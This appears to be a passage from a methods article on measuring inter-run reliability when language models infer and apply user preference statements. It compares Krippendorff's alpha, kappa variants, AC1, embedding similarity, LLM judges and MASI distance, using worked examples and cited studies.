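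Here $o_{ck}$ is the number in the cell for votes *c* and *k*, $n_c$ is the number of votes for *c*, and $n$ is the total number of votes. The off-diagonal cells contain 2 + 2 = 4 of the 20 votes, so $D_o$ = 4/20 = 0.20.

To understand $D_e$, imagine putting all 20 votes in a bag and drawing two. The 8 A votes can each pair with 12 votes that are not A, the 4 B votes with 16 that are not B, and the 8 N votes with 12 that are not N. That makes 96 + 64 + 96 = 256 mismatched pairs out of 20 × 19 = 380, so $D_e$ = 256/380 = 0.674. Then:

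$$\alpha = 1-\frac{0.20}{0.674}=0.70$$

The runs therefore disagree about 30% as often as they would if someone had shuffled their votes. An alpha of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the votes are correct. It is also unstable with so few comparisons. If run 2 had voted A instead of N on the last comparison, alpha would have been 0.55.

### When a statement rarely applies

Many preference statements are about things that seldom come up. Suppose two runs apply "prefers metric units" to 100 comparisons. Both vote N on 94 and both vote A on 2. On the other 4, one run votes A and the other votes N. Their percent agreement is 96%.

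The bag now contains 192 N votes and 8 A votes. Two votes drawn from it would nearly always match, so the expected disagreement is only 2 × 192 × 8 / (200 × 199) = 0.077. The observed disagreement of 0.04 is about half of that, so alpha is 0.48. These runs agree more often than the runs in the first example, yet their alpha is much lower.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990 for kappa, an older coefficient, and called it a paradox. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013) discusses 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities" in agreement coefficients. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that alpha's estimate of chance agreement mostly measures how unevenly the coders used the categories. In Feng and Zhao's view, chance agreement should come from guessing, and coders guess more on hard tasks than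 on easy ones. They cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the tasks became harder.

Feng and Zhao defend AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet that follows this idea. With two categories, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of votes in one of the categories. Gwet gets this by multiplying the probability that two guesses match, which is a half, by an estimate of how often coders guess. That estimate is highest when the votes split evenly and close to zero when nearly all are the same. For "prefers metric units", π is 0.04, so the estimated rate of guessing is 15% and the chance agreement is 7.7%. AC1 is then (0.96 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.96.

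Krippendorff rejects the focus on task difficulty. He holds that reliability concerns whether researchers can rely on the data, and that data can support a distinction only if the coders had to make it. On this view, the 94 shared N votes are very little evidence of whether the runs can recognise a comparison to which the statement applies. At least one run voted that it applied in six comparisons, and the runs agreed on two of the six. If both runs always vote N, the votes do not vary, so $D_e$ is zero and alpha is undefined. In *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding*, Krippendorff proposes measures of how much information a set of votes contains about reliability, comparable to the power of a statistical test. Feng and Zhao respond that the paradox persists even in data that meet his criteria for sufficient information.

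For preference statements, Krippendorff's argument is stronger. A vote of N has no effect on the predicted choice, because the executor only uses the votes for A and B. An AC1 of 0.96 mostly reflects agreement on the 94 comparisons in which the statement does nothing, but a developer needs to know about the other six. An alpha of 0.48 is not a good summary either, because it depends on so few votes. If the runs had agreed on A in two of the four comparisons where they split, alpha would have been 0.79. A developer who deletes every statement with a low alpha may therefore delete some that are clear but applied to too few comparisons.

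Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement for each category separately, which works well here. When one run votes N, the other also votes N 98% of the time, but when one votes A, the other votes A only 50% of the time. Another approach is to leave out rare codes, as Inverse Constitutional AI does by default. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) used three models to code students' survey answers and summarised agreement only for the 95 codes that appeared in at least 5% of answers. The median kappa for those codes was 0.88. A cut-off like this prevents misleadingly low figures, but it doesn't show how reliably the models applied the rare codes.

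### Applicability and direction

A single alpha does not distinguish disagreement about whether a statement applies from disagreement about which reply it favours, although the two affect the prediction differently. If the votes from two runs are A and N, the statement affects the prediction in only one run, but if they are A and B, it pushes the prediction in opposite directions.

In the ten comparisons above, both disagreements are about applicability. Now consider another pair of runs with the same totals of 8 A votes, 4 B votes and 8 N votes. These runs also disagree twice, but each time one votes A and the other votes B. Alpha is 0.70 again, since neither the observed nor the expected disagreement has changed. Separate coefficients reveal the difference:

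| | Both disagreements between A and N | Both disagreements between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for all three votes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Alpha for applicability (A or B against N) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Alpha for direction (A against B, where both runs voted for a reply) | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The first pair of runs needs a clearer rule for when the difference in length between two replies is small enough to ignore. The second pair has a worse problem, because "shorter" means different things in the two runs.

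Krippendorff takes a similar approach in his guide for ATLAS.ti. He measures whether coders agree that a passage is relevant, and then whether they chose the same code for the passages they identified as relevant. For preference statements, there is another reason to separate the two measurements. The researcher can randomise which reply is labelled A so that a statement favours A and B about equally often, which keeps rarity from distorting the alpha for direction. But relabelling can't make a rare statement apply more often, so the researcher should report the raw counts alongside the alpha for applicability.

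### Disagreements of different sizes

Some disagreements are more serious than others, and alpha can take this into account. Instead of counting every mismatch as 1, the researcher multiplies it by a squared distance, in both $D_o$ and $D_e$. For interval data, such as scores from −3 to +3 for how strongly a statement favours one reply, the distance is the numerical difference. A gap of one point then counts as 1 and a gap of three points counts as 9. For ordinal data, which have an order but no fixed spacing, the distance depends on how many votes lie between the two ranks. (Researchers can also define distances between sets of codes or between sentences, if they can decide how far apart two sentences are.)

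The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but nominal alpha, which treats the ratings as unordered categories, was only 0.48. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, and nominal alpha counts these as heavily as disagreements between the two extremes.

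A researcher could treat the three votes in the same way by setting A to 1, N to 0 and B to −1. A reversal from A to B would then count four times as much as a disagreement between A and N. The two pairs of runs in the table, both with a nominal alpha of 0.70, would get 0.83 and 0.32. This weighting makes sense for "prefers shorter replies", because N usually means that the lengths are about the same. It makes less sense for "prefers metric units", because N usually means that neither reply contains a measurement, which is not a midpoint between favouring one reply and the other.

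### Missing votes

Models sometimes return no usable vote, for example because they refuse to answer or choose both replies. Alpha can still use the other votes on that comparison. If *m* runs voted on a comparison, each pair of their votes has a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), so that every vote counts once however many runs voted. A comparison with only one vote is excluded because that vote has no other to pair with. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders assess 12 units and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One of the remaining 41 values is the only one for its unit, so he calculates alpha from the other 40 and gets 0.74.

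An N vote records a decision that the statement doesn't apply, so it is not a missing vote. If the researcher had entered the N votes in the first example as blanks, the data would have lost both disagreements. Only the five comparisons in which both runs voted for a reply would have remained, and alpha would have been a perfect 1.00.

Even truly missing votes can make a model look better than it is. If a model fails to give a usable answer mainly on difficult comparisons, alpha will reflect its performance on the easier ones. Reports of alpha should therefore include the share of unusable votes.

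### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and other coefficients

Researchers who work with language models often report kappa instead of alpha. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Several coefficients share this formula and differ only in how they estimate $A_e$. The oldest, S, assumes every category is equally likely. Scott's pi uses both coders' combined votes, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each coder's votes separately. Fleiss's kappa extends the calculation to more than two coders, but Artstein and Poesio point out that, despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

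| Coefficient | Model of chance | Ten comparisons | Hundred comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | 80% | 96% |
| S | All three votes equally likely | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa | Combined votes | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each run's own votes | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Combined votes, drawn without replacement | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| AC1 | Estimated rate of guessing | 0.71 | 0.96 |

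When the votes are fairly balanced, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. When one vote dominates, the coefficients fall into two groups that suggest opposite conclusions. It is best to choose a coefficient before seeing the data, since a researcher could otherwise pick whichever looks better. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same datasets.

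Another weakness of S is that unused categories increase it. Neither run voted B in the hundred comparisons, and if B had not been an option, S would have been 0.92 instead of 0.94.

Hayes and Krippendorff's main objection to Cohen's kappa is that it can be higher when coders disagree systematically. Suppose two models judge whether a statement applies to 100 comparisons. Both answer yes for 40 and no for 30, and they disagree on the remaining 30. If each model answers yes in half of the disagreements, Cohen's kappa is 0.39. If the same model answers yes in all 30, kappa rises to 0.44, even though that model is more lenient. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases. Models often disagree because one is more lenient, so alpha or Fleiss's kappa is a safer choice than Cohen's for comparing them.

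Alpha's advantages over Fleiss's kappa are mostly practical, since it also allows for missing votes and distances. It also includes a small correction for sample size, which is why it is 0.70 in the first example while Scott's pi is 0.69. Feng and Zhao complain that this correction rewards small samples, and it does raise alpha when there are few comparisons. If the same pattern of votes were repeated to make 100 comparisons instead of ten, alpha would fall from 0.703 to 0.689. But that difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty from having only ten comparisons.

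Each of these figures measures agreement on a single statement, and agreement on the whole list can be lower. Geng and colleagues' three models gave exactly the same set of codes to only 58.9% of the answers, although kappa was high for most individual codes. If two runs agree on 96% of votes for each of a constitution's five principles, and disagreements on one principle are unrelated to disagreements on the others, the runs will agree on all five votes in about 82% of comparisons.

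### Confidence intervals

An alpha calculated from a sample of comparisons is an estimate that would vary from sample to sample. Hayes and Krippendorff measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates alpha for each. Their version draws pairs of judgements, 10,000 times in the newspaper example, and gave a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81 for the alpha of 0.76. It also gave a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. These probabilities are more useful than a test of whether agreement is better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider that test irrelevant because data can easily pass it and still be too unreliable to use.

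For "prefers metric units", a 95% interval would extend from about zero to well above 0.80, which is too wide to tell whether the runs apply the statement well or badly. The lower end is near zero because a random sample of 100 comparisons, drawn with replacement from the original 100, has a 13% chance of containing neither of the two on which both runs voted A. In such a sample, alpha is zero or slightly negative.

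Hayes and Krippendorff require the units to be independent. Preference data often violate this requirement because one person may contribute dozens of comparisons about similar topics. If a model misinterprets one of that person's replies, it may well misinterpret the others for the same reason. Bootstrapping individual comparisons treats them as independent and makes the confidence interval too narrow. The researcher should resample users at random, with replacement, and include all of the comparisons from each user drawn.

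The difference can be large. Suppose the hundred comparisons came from ten users with ten comparisons each, and one user, an engineer, supplied all six comparisons in which at least one run voted A. When the researcher draws ten users with replacement, the engineer has a 35% chance of being left out. Every vote in such a sample is N, so alpha is undefined. The researcher should report how often this happens, because it shows that the evidence about the statement comes from one person. Software may not do any of this automatically. The manual for an R package hosted by R-universe lists two kinds of bootstrap, Krippendorff's and a non-parametric one, so a paper should also state which method produced its interval.

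### What the thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 mean

Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Many researchers treat these thresholds as a general standard. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 threshold to a remark in the 1980 edition about practice in content analysis. Krippendorff observed there that correlations between two coded variables tended not to be significant when the reliability of the coding was below 0.8, provided the disagreements were random.

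Reidsma and Carletta tested how much this condition matters when a machine learns from the coded data. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, introduced coding errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even from data with very low reliability. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy was misleadingly high because the test data contained the same errors. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even when kappa was above 0.8.

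Votes on preference statements can contain the same kind of error. If a model tends to judge that bulleted replies are shorter, a reward model trained on its votes may learn to favour bullets. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and checking whether one coder's labels predict the other's, which they should not if the disagreements are random.

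*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, shows how the thresholds work in practice. The study tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 invented interviews with refugees. It comes from KoboToolbox, which makes data-collection software for aid organisations that includes AI coding. Each model identified the speaker's main unmet need, using a codebook with nine categories such as food, physical safety and inclusivity. Two experienced people coded the interviews first, with an alpha of 0.94, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. Each model then coded every interview seven times, and the team compared its most frequent answer with the final human code.

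| Alpha | Label | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Reliable | 32 |
| 0.67 to 0.79 | Tentative | 6 |
| Below 0.67 | Unreliable | 8 |

These alphas measure accuracy against the human standard, not agreement between models, so two models could each reach 0.80 while making different mistakes. They also measure only how well the models applied a codebook, since the models received a finished one with definitions and rules for difficult cases.

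The labels can exaggerate small differences in alpha. Without its reasoning mode, Gemma-4-26b-a4b scored 0.664 and was labeled "unreliable", while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.672 and was labeled "tentative". That gap of 0.008 is about how much alpha changes when one of the 150 interviews is coded differently. A model's settings could matter far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 without its reasoning mode and 0.838 with it, so a verdict on the model would be meaningless without the setting.

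Marston and colleagues also examined what kinds of errors the models made, which sometimes changes how the models compare. GPT-5.4-mini, at a high reasoning setting, had a higher alpha than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning (0.876 against 0.838). But 3.6% of its codes had no connection to the interview, compared with 0.1% for Claude. In most of its errors, Claude chose a need that the speaker had presented as important but secondary. Nominal alpha counts both kinds of error equally, although an aid worker would probably much prefer a code for a secondary need to one unconnected to the interview.

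Unusable answers complicate the ranking too. At its high reasoning setting, o4-mini matched the human standard in 82.0% of all answers, and 7.2% were unusable. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning matched in 83.7% and always gave a usable answer. Yet o4-mini had the higher alpha, 0.888 against 0.815, partly because alpha used only the most frequent of the seven answers and treated invalid codes as missing.

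A high overall alpha can also hide a weakness in one category. GPT-oss-120b scored 0.876, well above the threshold, but did poorly on the 19 interviews in which the main problem was discrimination. It tended to code these under the service the speaker had been denied, such as medical treatment. An agency relying on its codes might send more medicine to a clinic that was turning people away. A developer should likewise calculate alpha for each preference statement, because an average over a whole constitution could stay above 0.80 while the models disagreed about the principle that mattered most to the user.

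## Deciding when two differently worded statements name the same preference

Krippendorff's alpha requires a distance between codes, which is easy to define for votes but not for the free text that discovery produces. Two runs on the same ten comparisons will rarely produce identical sentences, even if they identify the same preference, and how we decide which sentences match can change the result more than differences between the runs do.

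Any method should be able to handle these pairs:

- "Prefers concise replies" and "dislikes padding" share no important words, but they mean nearly the same thing. (Not exactly the same, since a long reply can be free of padding.)
- "Prefers detail" and "prefers brevity" concern the same property of a reply and favour opposite replies.
- "Prefers bullet points" and "prefers clear structure" are nested, because bullet points are one of several ways to give a reply a clear structure.

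### Embedding similarity with a cut-off

The cheapest method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which Inverse Constitutional AI groups its candidate principles. The researcher treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two statements count as naming the same preference if their cosine is above some cut-off, such as 0.70.

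Comparing embeddings usually works for pairs like "concise replies" and "padding", because embedding models give similar numbers to words that people use in similar contexts. But people also use opposites in similar contexts. Opposites seldom have a cosine near −1, although *SFT-TA* (2025), which compares themes written by models and by people, describes that value as "diametrically opposed meanings". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured the cosines between synonyms, antonyms and random words inside language models, and found that they were a poor guide to how the words were related. The models represented the difference between synonyms and antonyms only in particular internal activations, and the overall similarity hides it.

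Whole sentences have the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two sentences about Fulbright grants that differ only in the words "very well" and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. Each sentence has more than forty words, so a single "not" has little weight. The problem should be smaller in a statement of three or four words.

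*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested the problem on a larger scale, using embedding models to find arguments that supported or attacked a claim. With the best of the three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the request and the argument together, only reduced this to 38.5%. Training the embedding model on arguments from both sides reduced it to 2%, but made the model less sensitive to the topic. On one test set, the share of arguments that took the right side about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training data lessened this side effect in the stronger models. A researcher who trained an embedding model on preference statements would have to check for the same effect, since "prefers brevity" might start to match "prefers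 humour".

A simpler remedy is to record the property and the direction separately, as in "reply length: shorter", and to require an exact match on direction. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of PROSE, used a fixed format in an experiment where simulated users collected coloured shapes on a grid. Each preference was "likes" or "dislikes" followed by a colour or a shape. This format made it possible to score an inferred list against the user's actual preferences by intersection over union, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. PREDICT averaged 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary statements are harder to convert because the verb alone does not show the direction. "Dislikes padding" and "prefers concise replies" use opposite verbs, but both favour the shorter reply.

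The cut-off is another weakness, because no value is obviously right. *LLM-TA* (2025) chose its cut-off by testing how much different values changed the results, and used the same one for every system it compared. That makes the comparison fair, but the scores still depend on the cut-off. "Bullet points" and "clear structure" would probably get a mid-range similarity score, where a small change in the cut-off turns a match into a mismatch. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't show which statement is broader.

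### A language model as judge

A researcher can instead ask a language model how similar two statements are. In the PROSE experiments, GPT-4o compared each inferred description with the user's true preferences and chose one of five answers, from "not at all similar" (0) to "extremely similar" (4). The prompt included an instruction to analyse how the preferences would affect the user's writing, which should help the model identify "concise replies" and "dislikes padding" as the same preference.

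However, the scale has no score for opposites. If the judge rates "prefers detail" against "prefers brevity" as 0, the pair scores the same as two unrelated statements. If the judge gives partial credit because both concern length, the pair scores higher than unrelated statements, even though reversing a preference is a worse mistake than missing it. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) has the same problem. It asked GPT-4 whether two descriptions were similar in meaning, related or irrelevant, and scored these answers 1, 0.5 and 0. "Detail" and "brevity" are clearly related, so they would score 0.5. Researchers should add an "opposite" option with a negative score, and ask separately whether one statement includes the other.

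Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reported that PROSE's judge gave descriptions identical to the true preferences an average score of 3.87 out of 4, so it recognises a perfect match. PROSE's own descriptions averaged 1.49 and those of an older method, CIPHER, averaged 1.44. These scores did not always reflect how useful the descriptions were. For emails, the judge rated CIPHER's descriptions as closer to the truth (1.67 against 1.47), but the emails that models wrote from PROSE's descriptions fitted the users' preferences much better (1.24 against 0.33 on a scale from −2 to 2).

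The team had chosen this judge because its ratings correlated well with the quality of the resulting texts, at 0.73. The length of a description correlated almost as well, at 0.71, because every description in that test was a subset of the true preferences, so longer ones were more complete. The test therefore included no false or reversed preferences. It showed that the judge detects missing preferences, but not whether it detects reversed ones, such as "longer" in place of "shorter".

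People also disagree about which statements match. Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel (2025), in *The AI Co-Ethnographer*, compared three codebooks for the same interviews, two written by people and one by a language model, each with 31 to 34 codes. Three evaluators looked for pairs of codes that matched (worth 1 point), pairs in which one code contained the other (0.7) and pairs that partly overlapped (0.5). They found 35, 45 and 101 such pairs between one person's codebook and the model's. One evaluator used "partial overlap" for 38% of the codes and another never used it. Their overall scores for this pair of codebooks ranged from 0.56 to 0.73.

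Retkowski and colleagues averaged the evaluators' scores for each of the three pairs of codebooks, and the averages were between 0.55 and 0.64. They concluded that the model's codebook differed from the human codebooks no more than the human codebooks differed from each other. That may be right, but the evaluators' scores for a single pair differed more than the averages differed between pairs. Any study that relies on a judge, human or not, should have at least two judges rate the same sample of pairs, and should report how well the judges agree.

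### A shared codebook and MASI distance

Another option is to assign every statement to a code in a common codebook. Both "prefers concise replies" and "dislikes padding" would go under "brevity", while "prefers detail" would need its own code. Whether the nested pair, "bullets" and "structure", counts as a match depends on how the codebook was written. The runs agree if "structure" is the only relevant code but disagree if "bullets" is a separate one. A coarse codebook can therefore create agreement by leaving out the distinctions on which the runs differed.

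Assigning statements to codes can also introduce errors. In the study by Tamme and colleagues, the eight models applied a shared codebook with definitions, exclusions and examples, yet the alpha between models was only about 0.69. The study's codebooks also had a residual code for relevant content that fitted no other code. In a study of discovery, two statements under such a code should not count as a match, because they may express unrelated preferences.

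A run normally produces several statements about a person, so the researcher has to compare sets of codes. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, discusses a distance for this purpose:

$$d(X,Y)=1-\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}\times M$$

The fraction is again intersection over union. *M* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing.

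| Run 1 | Run 2 | Intersection over union | *M* | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {brevity, bullets} | {brevity, bullets} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {brevity, bullets} | {brevity} | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {brevity, bullets} | {brevity, humour} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| {brevity, bullets} | {humour} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight *M* makes an omission less serious than a conflict. In the second row, run 2 missed a preference but reported nothing that conflicts with run 1. In the third row, each run reports something that the other doesn't.

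The researcher can use these distances to calculate alpha, with people as the units. Suppose two runs describe three people. The runs produce {brevity, bullets} and {brevity} for the first person, {humour} both times for the second, and {brevity} and {brevity, humour} for the third. The distances are 2/3, 0 and 2/3, so the observed disagreement is their average, 0.44. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two of the six sets, which is 0.73, so alpha is 1 − 0.44/0.73 = 0.39. If every difference between sets had counted as a complete mismatch, alpha would have been 0.23.

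MASI does not distinguish opposite codes from unrelated ones. The distance between {brevity} and {detail} is 1, the same as between {brevity} and {humour}. The distance also depends on how finely the codebook divides preferences. If "brevity" were split into "few words" and "no padding", and each run that had used "brevity" now used both, the distance in the second row would fall from 0.67 to 0.56, although the runs would still disagree about the same thing.

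Researchers also need a rule for comparing two empty sets. Tamme and colleagues set the distance between them at zero, and their models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages uncoded when using their own codebooks. In discovery, this rule would give perfect agreement to two runs that found no preferences. The researcher should report how often that happens, or calculate alpha only for people for whom at least one run stated a preference.

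### Comparing the votes

A researcher can also ignore the wording, have a model apply both statements to the same comparisons, and count how often the votes match. *Explaining Datasets in Words* uses a version of this to check the properties that its algorithm finds in collections of texts. It calculates an F1 score, which is twice the number of texts to which both descriptions apply, divided by the number to which the first applies plus the number to which the second applies.

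Suppose that a model applies the three difficult pairs to 100 comparisons:

| Pair | First applies | Second applies | Both apply | Both favour the same reply | F1, applicability only | F1, same reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise replies / dislikes padding | 80 | 60 | 56 | 53 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Detail / brevity | 75 | 80 | 70 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Bullet points / clear structure | 20 | 60 | 19 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

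*Explaining Datasets in Words* only has to measure applicability, because a text either has a property or lacks it. For preference statements, applicability alone would make "detail" and "brevity" the most similar pair in the table. The researcher therefore has to count only the comparisons in which both statements favour the same reply, which lowers that pair's score to 0.05.

The counts also show when the comparisons covered by one statement fall mostly within those covered by another. "Bullet points" covers 20 comparisons and "clear structure" covers 60, with 19 in common. The F1 score alone would not distinguish this from two equally broad statements that partly overlap.

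Two different preferences can produce matching votes just because of which comparisons are in the data. "Prefers shorter replies" and "dislikes bulleted lists" may produce almost the same votes unless some comparisons are between a short reply with bullets and a long one in plain prose. A researcher who suspects this can search for such comparisons or have a model write some. If two statements rarely apply, the researcher will have too few votes to tell whether they are equivalent.

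Some mismatches come only from noise between runs. If "prefers concise replies" has an F1 of 0.80 with itself on a second run, then an F1 of 0.76 with "dislikes padding" is about as high as anyone could expect.

For preferences about writing, the researcher can compare texts instead of votes. In the PREDICT study, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored free-text preferences with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. They acknowledge that very differently worded preferences can have similar effects, such as "use hashtags for emphasis" and "write in the style of tweet". They therefore put more weight on whether the texts produced from the preferences suited the user than on BERTScore.

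Comparing votes seems the best of the four methods for statements meant to predict choices. It handles opposites without special treatment, and one can trace its mistakes to particular comparisons. It is weakest when a statement rarely applies. In those cases, a judge with an "opposite" option is more useful.

### Matching two lists

Comparing two lists of statements requires a rule for matching statements across the lists, even if the similarity between any two statements can be measured perfectly. One-to-one matching gives each statement at most one partner and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. The score is twice the number of acceptable pairs, divided by the total number of statements in the two lists.

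Suppose run 1 produces "prefers short, well-structured replies" and "likes humour", while run 2 produces "prefers short replies", "prefers well-structured replies" and "likes humour". The two sets describe the same preferences, but one of run 2's statements has no match in run 1, so the score is 4/5, or 0.80. If run 2 had replaced "prefers well-structured replies" with separate statements about bullet points, headings and numbered steps, the score would have been 4/7, or 0.57.

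PREDICT shows how much splitting compound preferences into components can affect the measured match. The full version of its method split them, while another version kept them whole. The full version's average BERTScore against the true preferences was 0.27 for summaries and 0.23 for emails, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 for the compound version. Yet the texts that the two versions produced suited the users about equally well. Researchers should therefore split the inferred and true preferences in the same way before matching them. This is easy for "short, well-structured replies", but it is less clear how to split "prefers professional replies".

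*Auto-TA* (2025) avoids both the cut-off and the one-to-one rule. It finds the closest partner for each theme in either list, and averages the similarities in both directions:

$$S(X,Y)=\frac12\left(\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Y}s(x,y)+\frac1{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}s(x,y)\right)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ is the cosine between two themes. Several statements can share a partner, so splitting a preference lowers the score only slightly. But one vague statement, such as "prefers good style", can match everything in the other list fairly closely, and ten rewordings of "prefers shorter replies" would all get full credit. Averaging in both directions still improves on the hit rate in LLM-TA, the share of human themes that have a match among the model's themes. Adding more themes, however poor, can raise a model's hit rate but never lower it.

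The one-to-one score is worth reporting alongside the two-way average. A high average with a low one-to-one score probably means the runs found similar preferences but divided them up differently.

### Six runs on one interview

Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, measured how consistently models find the same themes in a text. Three models, all since superseded, each analysed the same interview six times at a temperature of 0.7, so the runs could differ. The interview was with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. The team grouped themes with a cosine similarity above 0.70 and called a group a consensus theme if it appeared in at least three of the six runs. They also calculated Cohen's kappa for which themes were present, and the cosine similarity between theme descriptions, for all 15 pairs of runs.

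| Model | Mean kappa | Range of kappa | Mean cosine | Consensus themes | Runs containing each theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.907 | 0.745–0.977 | 95.3% | 6 | 3 to 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 0.672–0.988 | 92.6% | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.842 | 0.604–1.000 | 92.1% | 4 | 4 to 6 |

The kappa of 0.907, which would normally be excellent, does not fit the last column, because none of Gemini's themes appeared in all six runs. If five runs contain a theme and one doesn't, only 10 of the 15 pairs of runs agree about it, and if three runs contain it, only 6 pairs agree. Two runs can therefore agree, on average, on at most two thirds of these themes, and kappa is never higher than percent agreement. For the six consensus themes, the average agreement is 50%. The kappa must have come from a different way of deciding which themes were present, so it can't be evidence that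 the consensus themes are stable.

The mean cosine of 95.3% is also hard to reconcile with a chart of the similarities between Gemini's runs, where most values fall between 0.78 and 0.91. Jain and colleagues suggest reading the cosine as a percentage of semantic overlap, with anything above 90% counting as high consistency, but a cosine doesn't measure what percentage of meaning two texts share. Every theme in the study also concerns the same therapist and the same treatment, so two quite different themes from this interview might well have a high cosine just because both mention art and ketamine.

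The models also divided the material differently. GPT-4o had one theme for the therapist's use of a method called Internal Family Systems and another for her habit of offering art as an option, while Claude combined the two in a single theme. The study counts Internal Family Systems as a theme that all three models found, which is reasonable. Under one-to-one matching, however, GPT-4o's theme about offering art would be unmatched, even though Claude's theme includes the same point.

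Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one transcript and that consistency between runs does not guarantee accuracy. Their design is useful for repeating discovery, but the headline figures are weak evidence of how reliably a model would rediscover a theme, let alone a preference.

### Why similarity needs a baseline

What that study lacks is a measure of how similar its themes would have been if they had no reason to match. For preference statements, the researcher can get one by comparing statements about different people. Suppose two runs' statements about the same person have an average cosine of 0.82, and statements about different people average 0.74. Treating one minus the cosine as a distance and following the form of alpha gives:

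$$1-\frac{1-0.82}{1-0.74}=0.31$$

Most of the 0.82 agreement would remain if the runs had been given text about different people. Some of this background similarity comes from the wording, since nearly every statement begins with "prefers" and ends with "replies". Some comes from statements that suit almost anyone. If two runs produced "prefers clear and accurate replies" for every user, their cosine would be 1.00, even though the statement contains nothing specific to any user.

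The people in the baseline should have asked about similar subjects. If one person asks about Python and the others ask about cooking, the statements about the first person will probably resemble one another just because they mention code.

PRELUDE, the benchmark introduced with CIPHER, counts an inferred preference as correct if its BERTScore with that user's true preferences is higher than with any other user's. But the users have too much in common for this to work well. Four of the five sets of preferences for summaries include "short", "brief" or "concise". On the email task, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that an empty description was more accurate by this measure than anything a model had learned. Testing an empty description is an easy way to discover such a fault before relying on the measure.

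A high baseline can also reflect a real preference that most people share. If nearly everyone in a dataset dislikes refusals, two runs that correctly report this for each person will agree, but that agreement will add little to the corrected score. The uncorrected agreement may be more informative for an audit of what a group likes overall, but a company that personalises replies needs to know whether the runs identify differences between its users.

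Researchers should measure a separate baseline for opposites, because different people's statements are mostly unrelated and seldom contradict each other. They can reverse each statement, so that "prefers brevity" becomes "prefers detail", and measure its similarity to the original. If reversed statements also average 0.82, a cosine of 0.82 between statements from two runs does not even show that both statements favour the same reply.

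## Writing and revising a codebook of preferences

Two models that interpret "shorter" differently can vote differently on "prefers shorter replies". Qualitative researchers have the same problem with new codes, so they revise the codebook in rounds. They draft codes from part of the material, and two or more people then code a sample separately. The team measures agreement for each code, discusses the passages where the coders differed, and rewrites the definitions that caused the disagreement. They then test the revised codebook on fresh material.

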